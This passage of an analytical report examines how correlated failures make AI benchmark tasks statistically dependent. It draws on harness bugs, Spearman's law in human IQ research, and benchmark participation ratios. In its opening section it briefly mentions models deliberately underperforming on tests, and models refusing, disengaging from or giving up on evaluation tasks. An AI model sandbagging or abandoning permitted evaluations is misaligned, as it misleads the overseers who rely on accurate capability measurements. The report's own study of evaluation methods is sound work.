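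Limits on length and cost can also make tasks dependent. A model can work with only so much text at once, and a long task may exceed that limit before the agent finishes. Evaluators also cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis of cyberattack tests in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of token use, up to 50 million tokens. A much lower cap could therefore keep an agent from finishing many of the longer tasks, whatever their subject.

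Some failures come from scoring errors. A bug in HCAST, a suite of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. Other failures are refusals, which matter especially for dangerous capabilities because safety training may teach a model to decline these tasks. On one cybersecurity evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute found that models sometimes ended the test abruptly or stopped engaging with the task, and both were scored as failures. A model that deliberately underperforms would also fail many tasks together, regardless of its skills.

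Only some of these obstacles shrink as models improve. Better models should make fewer tool errors, and they may need fewer tokens for the same work. But greater skill won't fix a grader that marks correct answers wrong. Refusals depend on how a developer trains the model, so they could become more or less common in the next generation. Tool skill therefore behaves like the shared skill that spreads in the example, while harness faults and refusals are more likely to be the obstacle that remains.

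Shared causes can also produce passes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the official code for TAU-bench, a customer service test, included an agent whose instructions contained actual tasks from the benchmark. Such a leak makes tasks look dependent because agents that have seen them can pass several together.

Some faults affect only one task. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline section of the same benchmark. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. A few tasks had the same fault, such as two that required the agent to cancel reservations whose dates had passed. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The researchers found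 these faults partly because more capable agents failed some tasks relatively more often. Such a task can correlate negatively with the rest of the suite, and adding stronger models would not fix that.

Evaluators can't reliably find shared requirements by reading task descriptions. Sha and Zhao found that the software libraries tasks used, their difference in difficulty and the length of their solutions together explained only 10.6% of the variation in correlations between pairs of BigCodeBench tasks. They attribute the higher correlations in SWE-bench to a procedure all its tasks share, in which the agent reads a bug report, finds the relevant code, edits it and runs tests.

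### How the causes of failure differ between weak and strong models

Researchers can use logs to check whether stronger models have got past a shared requirement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) sorted failures on long programming tasks by cause. Tool errors made up 42.0% of the failures of Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model. For Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger one, the largest category was wrong solutions, at 35.9%. This is roughly what we would expect from the example when a shared skill spreads.

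Failures on SWE-bench show a similar shift, from finding the right code to editing it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) used a language model to identify the earliest step that went wrong in each unsuccessful run. More than half of the failures of a 30-billion-parameter model came at the first step, finding the right file. Most failures of a 550-billion-parameter model from the same family came later, when it had found the right file and lines but wrote a faulty change. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports that, in one harness, GPT-5 failed to find the right code in 11.4% of its 158 unsuccessful runs, while poor edits accounted for 67.7%. Smaller Qwen models failed at the search more often in every combination of harness and benchmark.

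The pattern also appears outside programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes a memory game in which a model opens boxes to find hidden tokens. In versions with images, the weaker models made more basic errors, such as naming a box that did not exist. The top models' errors were more often about the game itself, such as reopening a box they had already found empty.

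These findings are weaker evidence for falling dependence than they look. Finding the right file is a common step, but it isn't necessarily a common cause of failure, because a model may find the right file in one program and not in another. "Wrong solution" is a broad category that could cover many unrelated gaps in knowledge or a single recurring error. Strong models can also have an old problem again on a new suite. *Coherence Collapse* also tested models on PolyBench, which covers several programming languages, and failed searches became the most common problem there in one of the harnesses, at 47.0% of failures on average.

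A small experiment suggests the opposite. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) had two Anthropic models each write programs to evaluate 20 AI agents, with two sets of requirements per agent. The stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed on 14 of its 40 programs, nine of them because it left out a function that an evaluation library needed in its default mode. The weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed on 15 for various reasons, the most common of which accounted for six. Fixing Sonnet's repeated mistake would have raised its success rate from 65% to an estimated 87.5%.

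Haiku never made that mistake. Zhou and colleagues explain that it wrote simpler code, which less often used the part of the library where the problem arose. The shared cause was therefore new in the stronger model, and an estimate of dependence based on weaker models could miss such a cause entirely. But the experiment covers only two models, and the problem did not always make Sonnet fail. Sonnet failed for 11 of the 20 agents, and for eight of those it failed with only one of the two sets of requirements.

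Obstacles in the harness probably aren't the main cause of failure for frontier models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examined 6,028 logs of frontier models failing hard tasks, in their developers' own harnesses and in a generic one. In both types of harness, the most common problems were wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests. These seem more like missing skills than one shared obstacle. However, GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up on difficult tasks, more often in the generic harness than in OpenAI's own.

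### Discrete skills and general ability

The simplified example treats skills as present or absent. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory of how language models learn that does the same. In this theory, a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, called quanta, and models learn the most useful ones first. The theory ranks skills by how often they help to predict text and assumes that the kth skill has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, a skill that appears a tenth as often requires ten times as much training data.

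To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues trained small neural networks on 500 artificial subtasks, some of which appeared far more often than others. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while their average error fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in real language models. Their performance on a few tokens improved at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction.

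The theory is about predicting text, so applying it to agent tasks requires a further assumption. A skill that many tasks share probably comes up often in training, and if so, models should learn it before most of the specific skills. Dependence that comes from missing basic skills would then fade as models improve. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to training on limited text, where repeating the same text does not provide new rare skills. A shortage of fresh text could therefore prolong the gap between common and rare skills. However, the theory does not cover refusals or faulty harnesses, which are the obstacles most likely to make dependence rise.

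If all models learned skills in the same order, tasks would be much more dependent than in the simplified example. Suppose each task needs one skill. Any model that passed one task would also pass every task that needs a more common skill, and two tasks with the same pass rate would correlate perfectly. The results would look as if they came from a single ability, even though the skills were separate.

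Later work questions how far frequency alone determines the order in which models learn skills. In the Domino model from *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), each skill starts to improve after the one before it has been learned. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews several such accounts, including evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If this is common, a more capable model could gain a group of related abilities soon after learning one prerequisite. Tasks that look independent in models far from learning the prerequisite would then turn out to depend on it.

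The main alternative is a general factor, a single ability that accounts for much of the correlation among tasks. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out the simplest version as one of several models to compare. It is the earlier example of general ability plus a task-specific part, with a separate weight on general ability for each task. If the weights and the task-specific variation are the same for weak and strong models, an estimate from weaker models would apply to stronger ones after the evaluator adjusted for the spread of ability and for pass rates.

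There is good evidence that results on different benchmarks tend to rise together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that all 15 correlations among six benchmarks were positive, though the correlation between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge was only 0.04. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that found a mean correlation of 0.73. But positive correlations cannot show that a general ability exists, or that the task weights stay the same as models improve. The simplified example has no general ability, yet every pair of its tasks correlates positively as long as some models fail to meet the shared requirement.

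Advocates of general ability also disagree about the direction of change. Charles Spearman thought, based on tests of people, that general ability matters less among the more able. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, raises the opposite possibility for AI, that correlations among tasks strengthen as developers build more general systems. Generality in the sense of even performance does not indicate high ability, because, as he points out, a system that fails every task is as general as one that passes every task.

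### What happens when both kinds of skill improve

Real models are likely to gain shared and specific skills at the same time. Rearranging the formula from the simplified example shows what decides the outcome:

ρ / (1 − ρ) = (1 − s) × q / (1 − q)

The first factor on the right is the share of models that do not meet the shared requirement. The second is the odds that a model has a specific skill. If the share halves while the odds for each skill double, the correlation stays the same. The correlation rises if the odds grow by a larger factor than the share shrinks by, and falls if they grow by a smaller factor.

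Suppose that half the current models meet the shared requirement (s = 0.5) and each has half the specific skills (q = 0.5). They pass 25% of tasks, and the correlation between tasks is 0.33. The next generation passes 50%. If it improved mostly on the shared requirement (s = 0.9, q ≈ 0.56), the correlation falls to 0.11. If it improved mostly on specific skills (s = 0.55, q ≈ 0.91), the correlation rises to 0.82. If s is 0.75 and q is about 0.67, the correlation stays at 0.33. Both s and q increased in all three cases, and the pass rate is the same, but sixty tasks are equivalent to about 8, 1.2 and 2.9 independent tasks, respectively. Theory alone therefore does not determine whether greater capability makes tasks more or less dependent.

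## Evidence from human test takers

Since the 1920s, psychologists have compared how strongly scores on different mental tests correlate among weaker and stronger test takers. Their data resemble the pass/fail matrix, but the rows are people, the columns are tests such as vocabulary or spatial puzzles, and the entries are usually scores. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the general factor behind this tendency g. They disagree about whether g matters less among abler people, which would make those people's scores on different tests less closely related.

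### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1927 that scores on different mental tests correlate less strongly among people of higher ability. As Facon (2004) recounts in *Are correlations between cognitive abilities highest in low-IQ groups during childhood?*, Spearman compared 22 children with intellectual disabilities and 78 children of average ability. The mean correlation between tests was 0.78 among the children with disabilities and 0.47 among the others. Spearman thought of general ability, or g, as a kind of mental energy, and argued that the more of it a person has, the less an extra amount helps. Psychologists now call the pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns, or ability differentiation.

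With only 22 children in one group, this was thin evidence. In 1989 Detterman and Daniel returned to the question with the standardisation samples of two American IQ tests, the WAIS-R for adults and the WISC-R for children. These are the large samples that a publisher tests to set the norms. Detterman and Daniel sorted people into five IQ bands by their score on a single subtest, since grouping by total score would itself have lowered the correlations. Lynn later used similar bands for the Scottish sample of the children's test. Deary, Egan and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the Differentiation Hypothesis*, give the average correlations between subtests from both analyses:

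| IQ band | US adults | US children | Scottish children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 78 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 78–92 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 93–107 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 108–122 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Above 122 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

In all three samples, the correlations fall from the lowest band to the middle band and then roughly level off. Sixty tasks with the adults' correlations would have a design-effect count of 1.8 in the lowest band, 3.2 in the middle and 3.7 in the highest.

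Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (SLODR), combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a century. They found that as ability rises, the average correlation between tests falls, and so do the tests' loadings on g, which measure how strongly each score depends on g. The effect hardly changed over that century. But Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, point out that only slightly more than half of these studies directly confirmed the law.

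Some evidence also compares generations, which is closer to comparing older and newer AI models. IQ scores rose during the twentieth century, and Facon cites studies from several countries in which correlations between abilities fell over the same period. He takes this as support for the law, provided the rise in scores was a real rise in ability.

### Explanations for the effect

Detterman's explanation is that mental processes form a system in which some processes are central. A deficiency in a central process limits everything that depends on it, so a person with that deficiency does about equally badly on all the tests. Among people without such a deficiency, differences come from more specialised processes, which vary separately. The same mechanism explains the example of a requirement that all tasks share, where the correlation fell as more models met it.

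Another explanation, which Hernández-Orallo attributes to Spearman, is that problems only the ablest people can solve require a combination of many skills, so g accounts for less of the difference between those who solve them and those who don't. If Detterman is right, abler people's results should be less correlated even on easy tests, as long as the tests still distinguish between them. If the difficulty of the problems is responsible, the effect should depend on which tests people take.

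Arthur Jensen, another psychologist, compared g to money. Poor people spend their money on a few necessities, while rich people can invest in many different things. Similarly, he argued, people with a lot of g learn more and develop specialised skills. A related theory holds that schooling is the main cause of this specialisation. Facon doubts this theory because of figures Jensen published in 2003. If schooling made people's abilities more distinct, the correlations between those abilities should fall with age among people of above-average IQ, who stay in school longer. In Jensen's figures, the correlations for this group were 0.15 at ages 6 to 11 and 0.22 at ages 55 to 74. The gap between the groups widened with age because correlations among people of lower IQ rose more, from 0.21 to 0.40.

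Young children may not show the effect at all. Facon analysed results from 574 French children aged 4 to 9, and the average correlation was 0.18 in both the low-IQ and the high-IQ half. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, with about 800 to 4,000 children in each analysis. The less able half had the stronger common component at every age, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

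### Task difficulty and unequal spread

*Challenging the “Law of Diminishing Returns”* (Fogarty and Stankov, 1995) argues that the effect depends on using tests that are too easy for able people. It compares this to ranking weightlifters with moderate weights. Strong lifters can all lift them, so the results separate only the weak ones. Heavy weights would separate the strong lifters but barely separate the weak ones.

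To test this, Fogarty and Stankov chose 25 high-scoring and 20 low-scoring boys from a group of 141 and gave them two pairs of tests, first one test at a time and then both tests of a pair at once. When the boys did two tests at once, the correlation between their results on the two pairs was 0.44 in the high-scoring group and −0.02 in the low-scoring group, the opposite of what Spearman's law predicts. The difference was significant on a one-sided test of those two correlations, but not when they compared the full correlation matrices. In a second study, 28 high-ability and 29 low-ability adults took simple speed tests that were easy for everyone, and the correlations were about the same in both groups.

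These samples are too small to overturn the larger studies. Fogarty and Stankov also gave both groups the same tests, although Hernández-Orallo describes the experiment as matching the difficulty of the tests to each group. On average, the high-scoring boys answered about 59% of the paired questions correctly, and the low-scoring boys about 36%. The experiment suggests that the choice of tests can reverse the direction of the effect, which is a problem for any comparison that uses a single set of tasks.

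Jensen raised a different objection, that abler groups tend to vary less in ability, which lowers the correlations. For spread alone to explain why the adults' correlation was 0.56 in the lowest band and 0.26 in the highest, the earlier formula, A / (A + S), requires the variance A in general ability to be about 3.6 times as large in the lowest band. That is a big difference for two bands that are equally far from the average and both open-ended, but unequal spread could explain part of the gap between the correlations.

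Deary and colleagues note that the usual correction for restriction of range assumes the same relationship between tests at every level of ability, which contradicts Spearman's law. They instead built groups with the same spread from the results of 10,535 Irish pupils on eight aptitude tests. For each test in turn, they used the scores to pick one group centred below the average and one above it, each with about half the spread of the whole sample, and analysed the other seven tests. The groups differed by about 20 IQ points.

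The largest common component accounted for about 50% of the variance in the less able groups and 48% in the more able ones. When Deary and colleagues selected groups by verbal, numerical or spatial ability, the difference averaged 6.5 percentage points, but when they selected by abstract reasoning, the component accounted for more of the variance in the more able groups. They suggest disregarding the abstract reasoning result because only 303 pupils qualified for the abler groups, compared with 1,164 for the less able. That may be right, but they decided this after seeing the data. They also checked whether the tests were less reliable for able pupils, which would have artificially lowered the correlations, and found this in only one test in eight.

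The effect may have been so small because the groups had equal spread, or because they left out most people with an IQ below 80, among whom Detterman and Daniel had found by far the highest correlations. If Detterman's explanation is correct, we would expect leaving these people out to shrink the effect, since few pupils in the normal range would have a serious deficiency in a central process.

### Moderated factor models

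Dividing people into groups discards information and makes the result depend on where the divisions fall. A moderated factor model avoids this by using the whole sample. An ordinary factor model gives each test a fixed loading on g, while a moderated one lets the loading change with ability. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* describes a common version, which adds a squared term:

score = λ₁g + λ₂g² + a part specific to the test

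If λ₂ is negative, each further increase in g raises the score by less, as Spearman's law predicts.

The best estimate of λ₂ comes from *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, which pooled data on 42,207 German children and adolescents from 29 standardisation samples. The average was −0.046 (95% confidence interval −0.064 to −0.028), so the effect is small but clearly present. As an illustration, suppose that λ₁ is 0.7 and that the part specific to each test has a variance of 0.51 at all levels of ability. If two groups each have half the population's standard deviation in ability, and are centred one standard deviation below and above the population average, the correlation between tests is about 0.24 in the weaker group and 0.15 in the stronger one. For sixty tasks, the design-effect count is then about 4 in the weaker group and about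 6 in the stronger one.

In these models, a test with too few hard questions can also produce a negative λ₂, because its ceiling flattens the curve at the top. Hernández-Orallo cites a 2013 paper in which Murray and colleagues argue that Spearman's law could be a statistical artefact.

Korneev and colleagues tested whether moderated models can be used to distinguish a real effect from an artificial one. They simulated one set of scores with a real effect and two without. In one of the latter, the test had more easy questions than hard ones, and in the other, the sample left out the ablest people. Both gave mildly skewed scores, like those of the 11,335 military recruits they also analysed. When they let only the loadings vary, the estimated change with ability was between −0.02 and −0.03 where the effect was real, between −0.02 and −0.05 with too many easy questions, and between −0.06 and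 −0.09 with the ablest people missing.

An artefact can therefore look as large as the real effect, or larger. Other results from the models can help tell the two apart. For example, the variance specific to each test rose with ability where the effect was real and fell where there were too many easy questions. Even so, Korneev and colleagues conclude that the method cannot clearly distinguish the real effect from artificial ones. Transforming the scores to a normal distribution, as Arden and Plomin did, removes the skew, but a real effect can also skew scores on g, so the transformation might hide it.

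Conditions during the test may also cause the pattern. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) shows by simulation that the pattern can arise if low motivation, illness or trouble with the language affects some people's scores more than others'. A person who is ill does worse on everything, much as an AI agent with a broken tool does, and a low-scoring group will contain more such people. Deary and colleagues mention a 1964 report that correlations between tests were higher when drugs impaired people's performance. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance and variance* (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021) reports that a separate statistical dependency shifts two common indicators of Spearman's law in opposite directions, which makes it hard for any dataset to support the law on both.

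Studies of the Wechsler tests still disagree. An analysis of later versions of the tests that Detterman and Daniel used found no evidence for the law in large samples from the United States, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) also examined Wechsler tests. The links between skills were notably weaker in people of higher intelligence, according to *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on the research. A small decline in these links as ability rises seems more likely than none, at least in older children and adults, but nobody has shown how much of it comes from the tests.

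### Using the human research to study AI models

Researchers comparing weaker and stronger AI models can borrow most of Deary and colleagues' design, which gives the groups equal spread and uses separate tasks to form the groups and to measure correlations. Given Fogarty and Stankov's results, they should also repeat the comparison on tasks of different difficulty, including some that each group passes about half the time. They can check the logs for tool faults and refusals, the AI equivalents of illness and low motivation.

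The size of the human effect is useful for planning. In the illustration based on the German estimate, the count rose from 4 to 6, which would lower the design-effect bound after sixty failures from 52% to 39%. Claims about the stronger group would be slightly safer than the weaker group's correlations suggest. Measuring an effect of that size precisely took tens of thousands of test takers, and there are at most a few dozen frontier models.

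None of this is evidence that AI models follow the same pattern. People in a standardisation sample are separate individuals with similar brains, and the test publisher chooses them to represent a whole population. AI models come from a few developers, often share training data or a base model, and improve at whatever skills their developers work on. The low correlations among able people may also depend on something AI models lack, such as a central process that is intact in nearly everyone of average ability. Psychologists also had test results from people at the top of their range, whereas an inability claim often concerns a model stronger than any in the model population. Spearman's law is therefore a hypothesis to test on AI models, and it did not appear in Hernández-Orallo's own experiments with artificial agents.

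## Correlations among AI models sorted by capability

Researchers have sorted AI systems by ability, as psychologists have done with test takers, and compared the correlations between tasks in each group. Hernández-Orallo did this in 2019 with small game-playing programs, and later studies cover thousands of language models. If the correlations are the same in every group, an estimate of task dependence from weaker models has some chance of holding for stronger ones.

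### Game-playing programs and random agents

Hernández-Orallo took his first dataset from a 2015 competition for programs that play unfamiliar video games. The 23 programs played 49 games at five levels each, with five attempts per level. He treated each level as a separate task, which gave 245 tasks, and scored each program by the share of attempts it won. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, and about 40% of task pairs were negatively correlated.

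He then sorted the controllers by average score and computed the correlation in overlapping groups, ranging in size from five to 20 controllers. He found no clear trend with ability. In the groups of 14 and 11, the correlations fell slightly as ability rose, and the 95% intervals for those slopes exclude zero. But neighbouring groups share all but one of their members, so the intervals are much too narrow.

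One step in the analysis could have hidden the decline in correlation that Spearman's law predicts for more capable controllers. Some tasks had no winning controller, which left their correlations undefined, so Hernández-Orallo added a tiny random number to every result. Two tasks without winners then correlate only by chance, at about zero on average. Groups of weak controllers probably contain more such tasks, which would lower their average correlation.

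He also gave more capable groups harder tasks, measuring difficulty by how often the controllers failed. The correlations then rose slightly with capability, and the five best controllers had an average correlation of about 0.13 on the 53 hardest tasks. This is the reverse of Spearman's law, but with only five controllers it is very weak evidence.

His second experiment used artificial worlds, each a row of 21 cells containing 0 or 1. One of 256 fixed rules updates the cells at each step. An agent, a short random program, moves along the row, changes cells and earns a reward for having 1s nearby. Across 400 agents and all 256 rules, the average correlation was 0.125. It was higher among the weakest and strongest agents than among those in the middle, and it declined slightly overall as capability increased.

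This shape probably comes from the spread of ability. By the variance formula behind the design effect, if each of n tasks has a variance of 1 and their average correlation is ρ, the variance of the agents' average scores is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With 256 tasks and a correlation of 0.125, this gives 0.128, the variance he measured. The average correlation therefore nearly equals the variance of the average scores. Most agents scored near the average, so a group from the middle covers a narrow range and has a low correlation. Jensen objected that unequal spread causes the pattern in the human studies, and his objection applies here almost by definition.

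Hernández-Orallo suspected that agents which filled the row with 1s did well under most of the rules. To remove this advantage, he reversed the reward in half the worlds and let agents detect whether their last reward had been high. The average correlation among 256 agents fell to 0.004. For sixty tasks, this would raise the design-effect count from about 7 to about 49, only because one strategy no longer worked everywhere. When he matched task difficulty to ability in this version, correlations again rose very slightly with ability. He concedes that such simple agents may be too weak for diminishing returns to have set in.

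### Participation ratios for 22 benchmarks

In a preprint from March 2026, Sha and Zhao computed participation ratios for 22 benchmarks, using more than 8,400 model evaluations in total. A ratio near 1 means that the tasks all rank models much the same way. Their tetrachoric version of the ratio is about half as large.

| Benchmark | Tasks or scores | Models | Participation ratio | Tetrachoric version |
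|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, instruct version | 1,140 | 126 | 33.0 | about 17 |
| BigCodeBench, complete version | 1,140 | 153 | 28.9 | about 16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 134 | 7.9 | about 4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 | 47 | 6.8 | about 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 | 52 | 6.2 | about 3 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, six benchmarks | 6 | 4,576 | 1.7 | about 1 |
| BFCL | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 | about 1 |

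BFCL, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, has 20 categories, but the largest principal component accounts for 81% of the variance. GAIA and EvalPlus have even lower ratios, both 1.2, but Sha and Zhao had only three scores per model for GAIA and four for EvalPlus, so those ratios could not have exceeded 3 and 4, respectively.

Even the figure of 29 for BigCodeBench is misleading. Sha and Zhao compared the principal components with those from 100 random shuffles of the data and found that only eight were larger than chance would produce. The eighth exceeded the chance level by just 3%. They also randomly split the models in half 50 times and compared the components from the two halves. The first component matched well (average correlation 0.86) and the second moderately (0.69), but from the third onward the average was below 0.5.

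Most of the apparent structure therefore does not carry over even between random halves of the same model population. The count could still transfer when the components do not, because it depends on their sizes, not on what they represent. But an evaluator could not use such unstable components to predict which tasks a stronger model would fail together.

The preprint contains some conflicting figures. It describes 29 as the highest ratio in the collection, although its table lists 33.0 for the instruct version. It also reports that the largest component of SWE-bench Verified accounts for 34.4% of the variance in one place and 50.5% in another. These conflicts don't affect the broad contrast between BigCodeBench and BFCL, which remained when Sha and Zhao cut the data to equal numbers of tasks and models. However, small differences between the preprint's figures deserve little weight.

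### From weak to strong on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Sha and Zhao's most direct comparison of weaker and stronger models uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Each of the 4,576 models has six scores, which cover following instructions (IFEval), varied reasoning puzzles (BBH), mathematics (MATH), science questions (GPQA), reasoning about short stories (MuSR) and knowledge across many subjects (MMLU-Pro).

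Sha and Zhao sorted the models by their average score and computed the participation ratio for 500 models at a time, moving up 200 places at each step. The ratio fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle of the ranking, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

If all six scores had equal variance and every pair had the same correlation, each ratio would correspond to a single correlation:

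| Part of the ranking | Participation ratio | Implied correlation | Design-effect count for six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest models | 2.65 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Upper middle | 1.40 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Strongest models | 2.52 | 0.53 | 1.7 |

Suppose an evaluator had seen only the models up to the upper middle. Assuming that the correlation stayed at 0.81 would have overstated how redundant the scores were among the strongest models, and extending the downward trend in the ratio would have overstated it even more. Both errors are cautious, since they make the evidence from repeated failures look weaker. An estimate from the weakest models would have made that evidence look too strong if applied to the upper middle, but it would have been about right for the strongest models, because the ratio's fall and recovery nearly cancel out.

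Part of the fall is probably real. When Sha and Zhao standardised the variances within each group and recomputed the ratios, the downward trend became stronger. Kendall's τ, which is −1 for a steady fall and 1 for a steady rise, went from −0.42 to −0.72. But the p-values are too low because the roughly 21 groups overlap. Neighbouring groups share 300 of their 500 models, and only nine groups of 500 would fit without overlap.

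Standardisation doesn't remove the effect of guessing either. Weak models may score close to chance on GPQA, in which case most of the variation among them is random. Random variation lowers correlations, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it as much weight as real differences on other benchmarks. Some of the decline from the weakest models upward could therefore occur only because stronger models guess less, which makes their scores more reliable.

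The recovery among the strongest models is less certain. When Sha and Zhao repeatedly drew 300 models from each group, the ratio was 1.08 higher in the top group than in the upper-middle group, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.35. A few unusual models therefore don't explain the difference, but unequal variances might. Sha and Zhao do not report whether the recovery remains after standardisation. It may have shrunk, because a recovery at the top weakens the downward trend, and the trend was stronger after standardisation.

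Sorting the models by average score also lowers the correlations within each group, which raises the participation ratio most where many models have similar averages. This is usually in the middle of a ranking, so sorting probably didn't produce the U-shape. Sha and Zhao attribute the rise among the top models to their developers' different priorities, such as reasoning, following instructions or knowledge. If they are right, the rise depends on which developers' models were at the top, and it may not continue in stronger models.

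BigCodeBench, which has results for individual tasks, showed no recovery. When Sha and Zhao ordered its models by overall performance, the ratio fell steadily from 4.9 to 2.7. Both values are so far below the 29 for all 153 models that the groups must have been small. Sha and Zhao did not apply the check that removed a similar decline over time on SWE-bench Verified, so tasks that nearly every strong model passes could explain the decline on BigCodeBench.

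### Changing the set of models

The same preprint shows that a correlation can depend heavily on which models an evaluator includes, even without sorting them by ability. The clearest case is the correlation between MATH and MuSR, which is about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188. The subset consists of models with public scores on each benchmark's subtasks, and it has a larger share of well-known models than the full ranking.

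Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to model size, but their figures make that doubtful. Controlling for size lowers the correlation among all models to +0.32 but barely changes the one in the subset, from −0.64 to −0.63. Within the subset, the correlation is more negative for models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (−0.68) than for larger ones (−0.30). So something else about the selection must account for most of the difference, perhaps how developers of well-known models trained them. An evaluator who wants familiar, well-documented models would make much the same selection.

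BBH and MMLU-Pro, by contrast, stay strongly correlated across quite different groups of models. Their correlation is 0.96 in the full ranking and between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups, which Sha and Zhao formed by model family, size and whether a model is open source. The lowest value comes from models with at least 30 billion parameters, but a drop from 0.96 to 0.88 could easily come from a narrower range of ability in that subgroup. The participation ratio for all six benchmarks was also fairly stable, between 1.49 and 2.20 in the seven subgroups.

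The ratio for MMLU-Pro itself was much less stable. It was 6.8 with 47 models from the benchmark's own records and 20.8 with 118 models from the leaderboard, on nearly the same number of questions. Sha and Zhao attribute the increase to the larger number of models, which reveals more ways to differ, but this can account for only a small part of it. By the approximation that Chun and colleagues derived for small samples, a ratio of 6.8 with 47 models corresponds to a true ratio of about 8, so 118 models should give about 7.5. Most of the threefold increase must come from the kinds of model in each set. The leaderboard's models may cover a narrower range of ability, or may guess more often, which would add random variation.

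### Choosing different tasks

Sha and Zhao also held the BigCodeBench models fixed and varied the tasks. The ratio was about 18 for a hundred tasks that all use one software library, pandas, and about 19 for a hundred tasks spread over seven libraries. It fell to about 10 when they chose the hundred tasks with the most similar patterns of passes and failures. Varying the subject matter of a test suite may therefore do little to make its tasks independent.

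They then tried to build the broadest possible set of tasks by repeatedly adding whichever one raised the ratio most. Fifty tasks chosen this way had a ratio of 37.8. Fifty independent tasks would have almost the same ratio with 153 models, since 50 × 153/(50 + 153) is 37.7. The procedure may have found tasks that are independent, or it may have favoured tasks whose results were mostly random.

For comparison, Sha and Zhao report a ratio of only 4.2 for fifty randomly chosen tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their ratio of 18 or 19 for a hundred tasks, because under the small-sample approximation, halving the number of tasks should lower the ratio only to about 15 or 16. The selection procedure's advantage is probably much smaller than their comparison implies.

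In one test, they selected tasks using the weakest 60% of models and checked how well those tasks ranked the strongest 40%. On SWE-bench, a hundred selected tasks reproduced the full benchmark's ranking with a τ of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for random tasks. Choosing the tasks with the highest variance among the weaker models worked badly in every comparison. Those are the tasks that about half the weaker models pass, and they are often easy for the stronger ones.

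This is modest evidence that a useful set of tasks remains useful for stronger models, but it does not show that the effective task count transferred. The result concerns how well the tasks rank models, and a set of highly redundant tasks can rank models very well. On BFCL, Sha and Zhao came close to the full ranking with only 8% of the tasks because the tasks overlap so much.

### Model size and general ability

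Differences in model size alone can make tasks look dependent. Ryan Kearns measured this effect in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The thesis uses more detailed data from the same leaderboard, with 4,395 models' scores on 19 BBH subtasks, such as spotting sarcasm or tracking objects as people swap them.

The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. For each subtask, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, starting from the score that guessing would give. The residuals had an average correlation of 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. For sixty tasks, the design-effect count would rise only from 1.5 to 2.0. In the additive formula, A/(A + S), the drop in correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 corresponds to removing about half the variance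 in general ability.

The remaining correlation of 0.48 is too high to attribute to shared obstacles alone. Model size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in each subtask, and models of the same size can differ greatly in the quality of their training. Much of the correlation could therefore still come from differences in general strength between models, which a claim about one model should exclude.

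Kearns also examined the general factor that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found in language models and called artificial general ability. It correlated strongly with model size, so Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected size. A standard factor model of the BBH scores also had one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance shared between subtasks. Kearns's preferred model treats size as a cause of ability and stretches the scores near the top and bottom of the scale. It had two large factors instead, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance.

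Kearns credits this mainly to separating size from ability. But a version that stretched the scores and left out size gave almost the same result, with 41% and 37%, so the change of scale seems to be responsible. Whether a general factor dominates therefore depends partly on the scale a researcher chooses, and finding a dominant factor is a poor basis for assuming that tasks relate to ability in the same way among stronger models.

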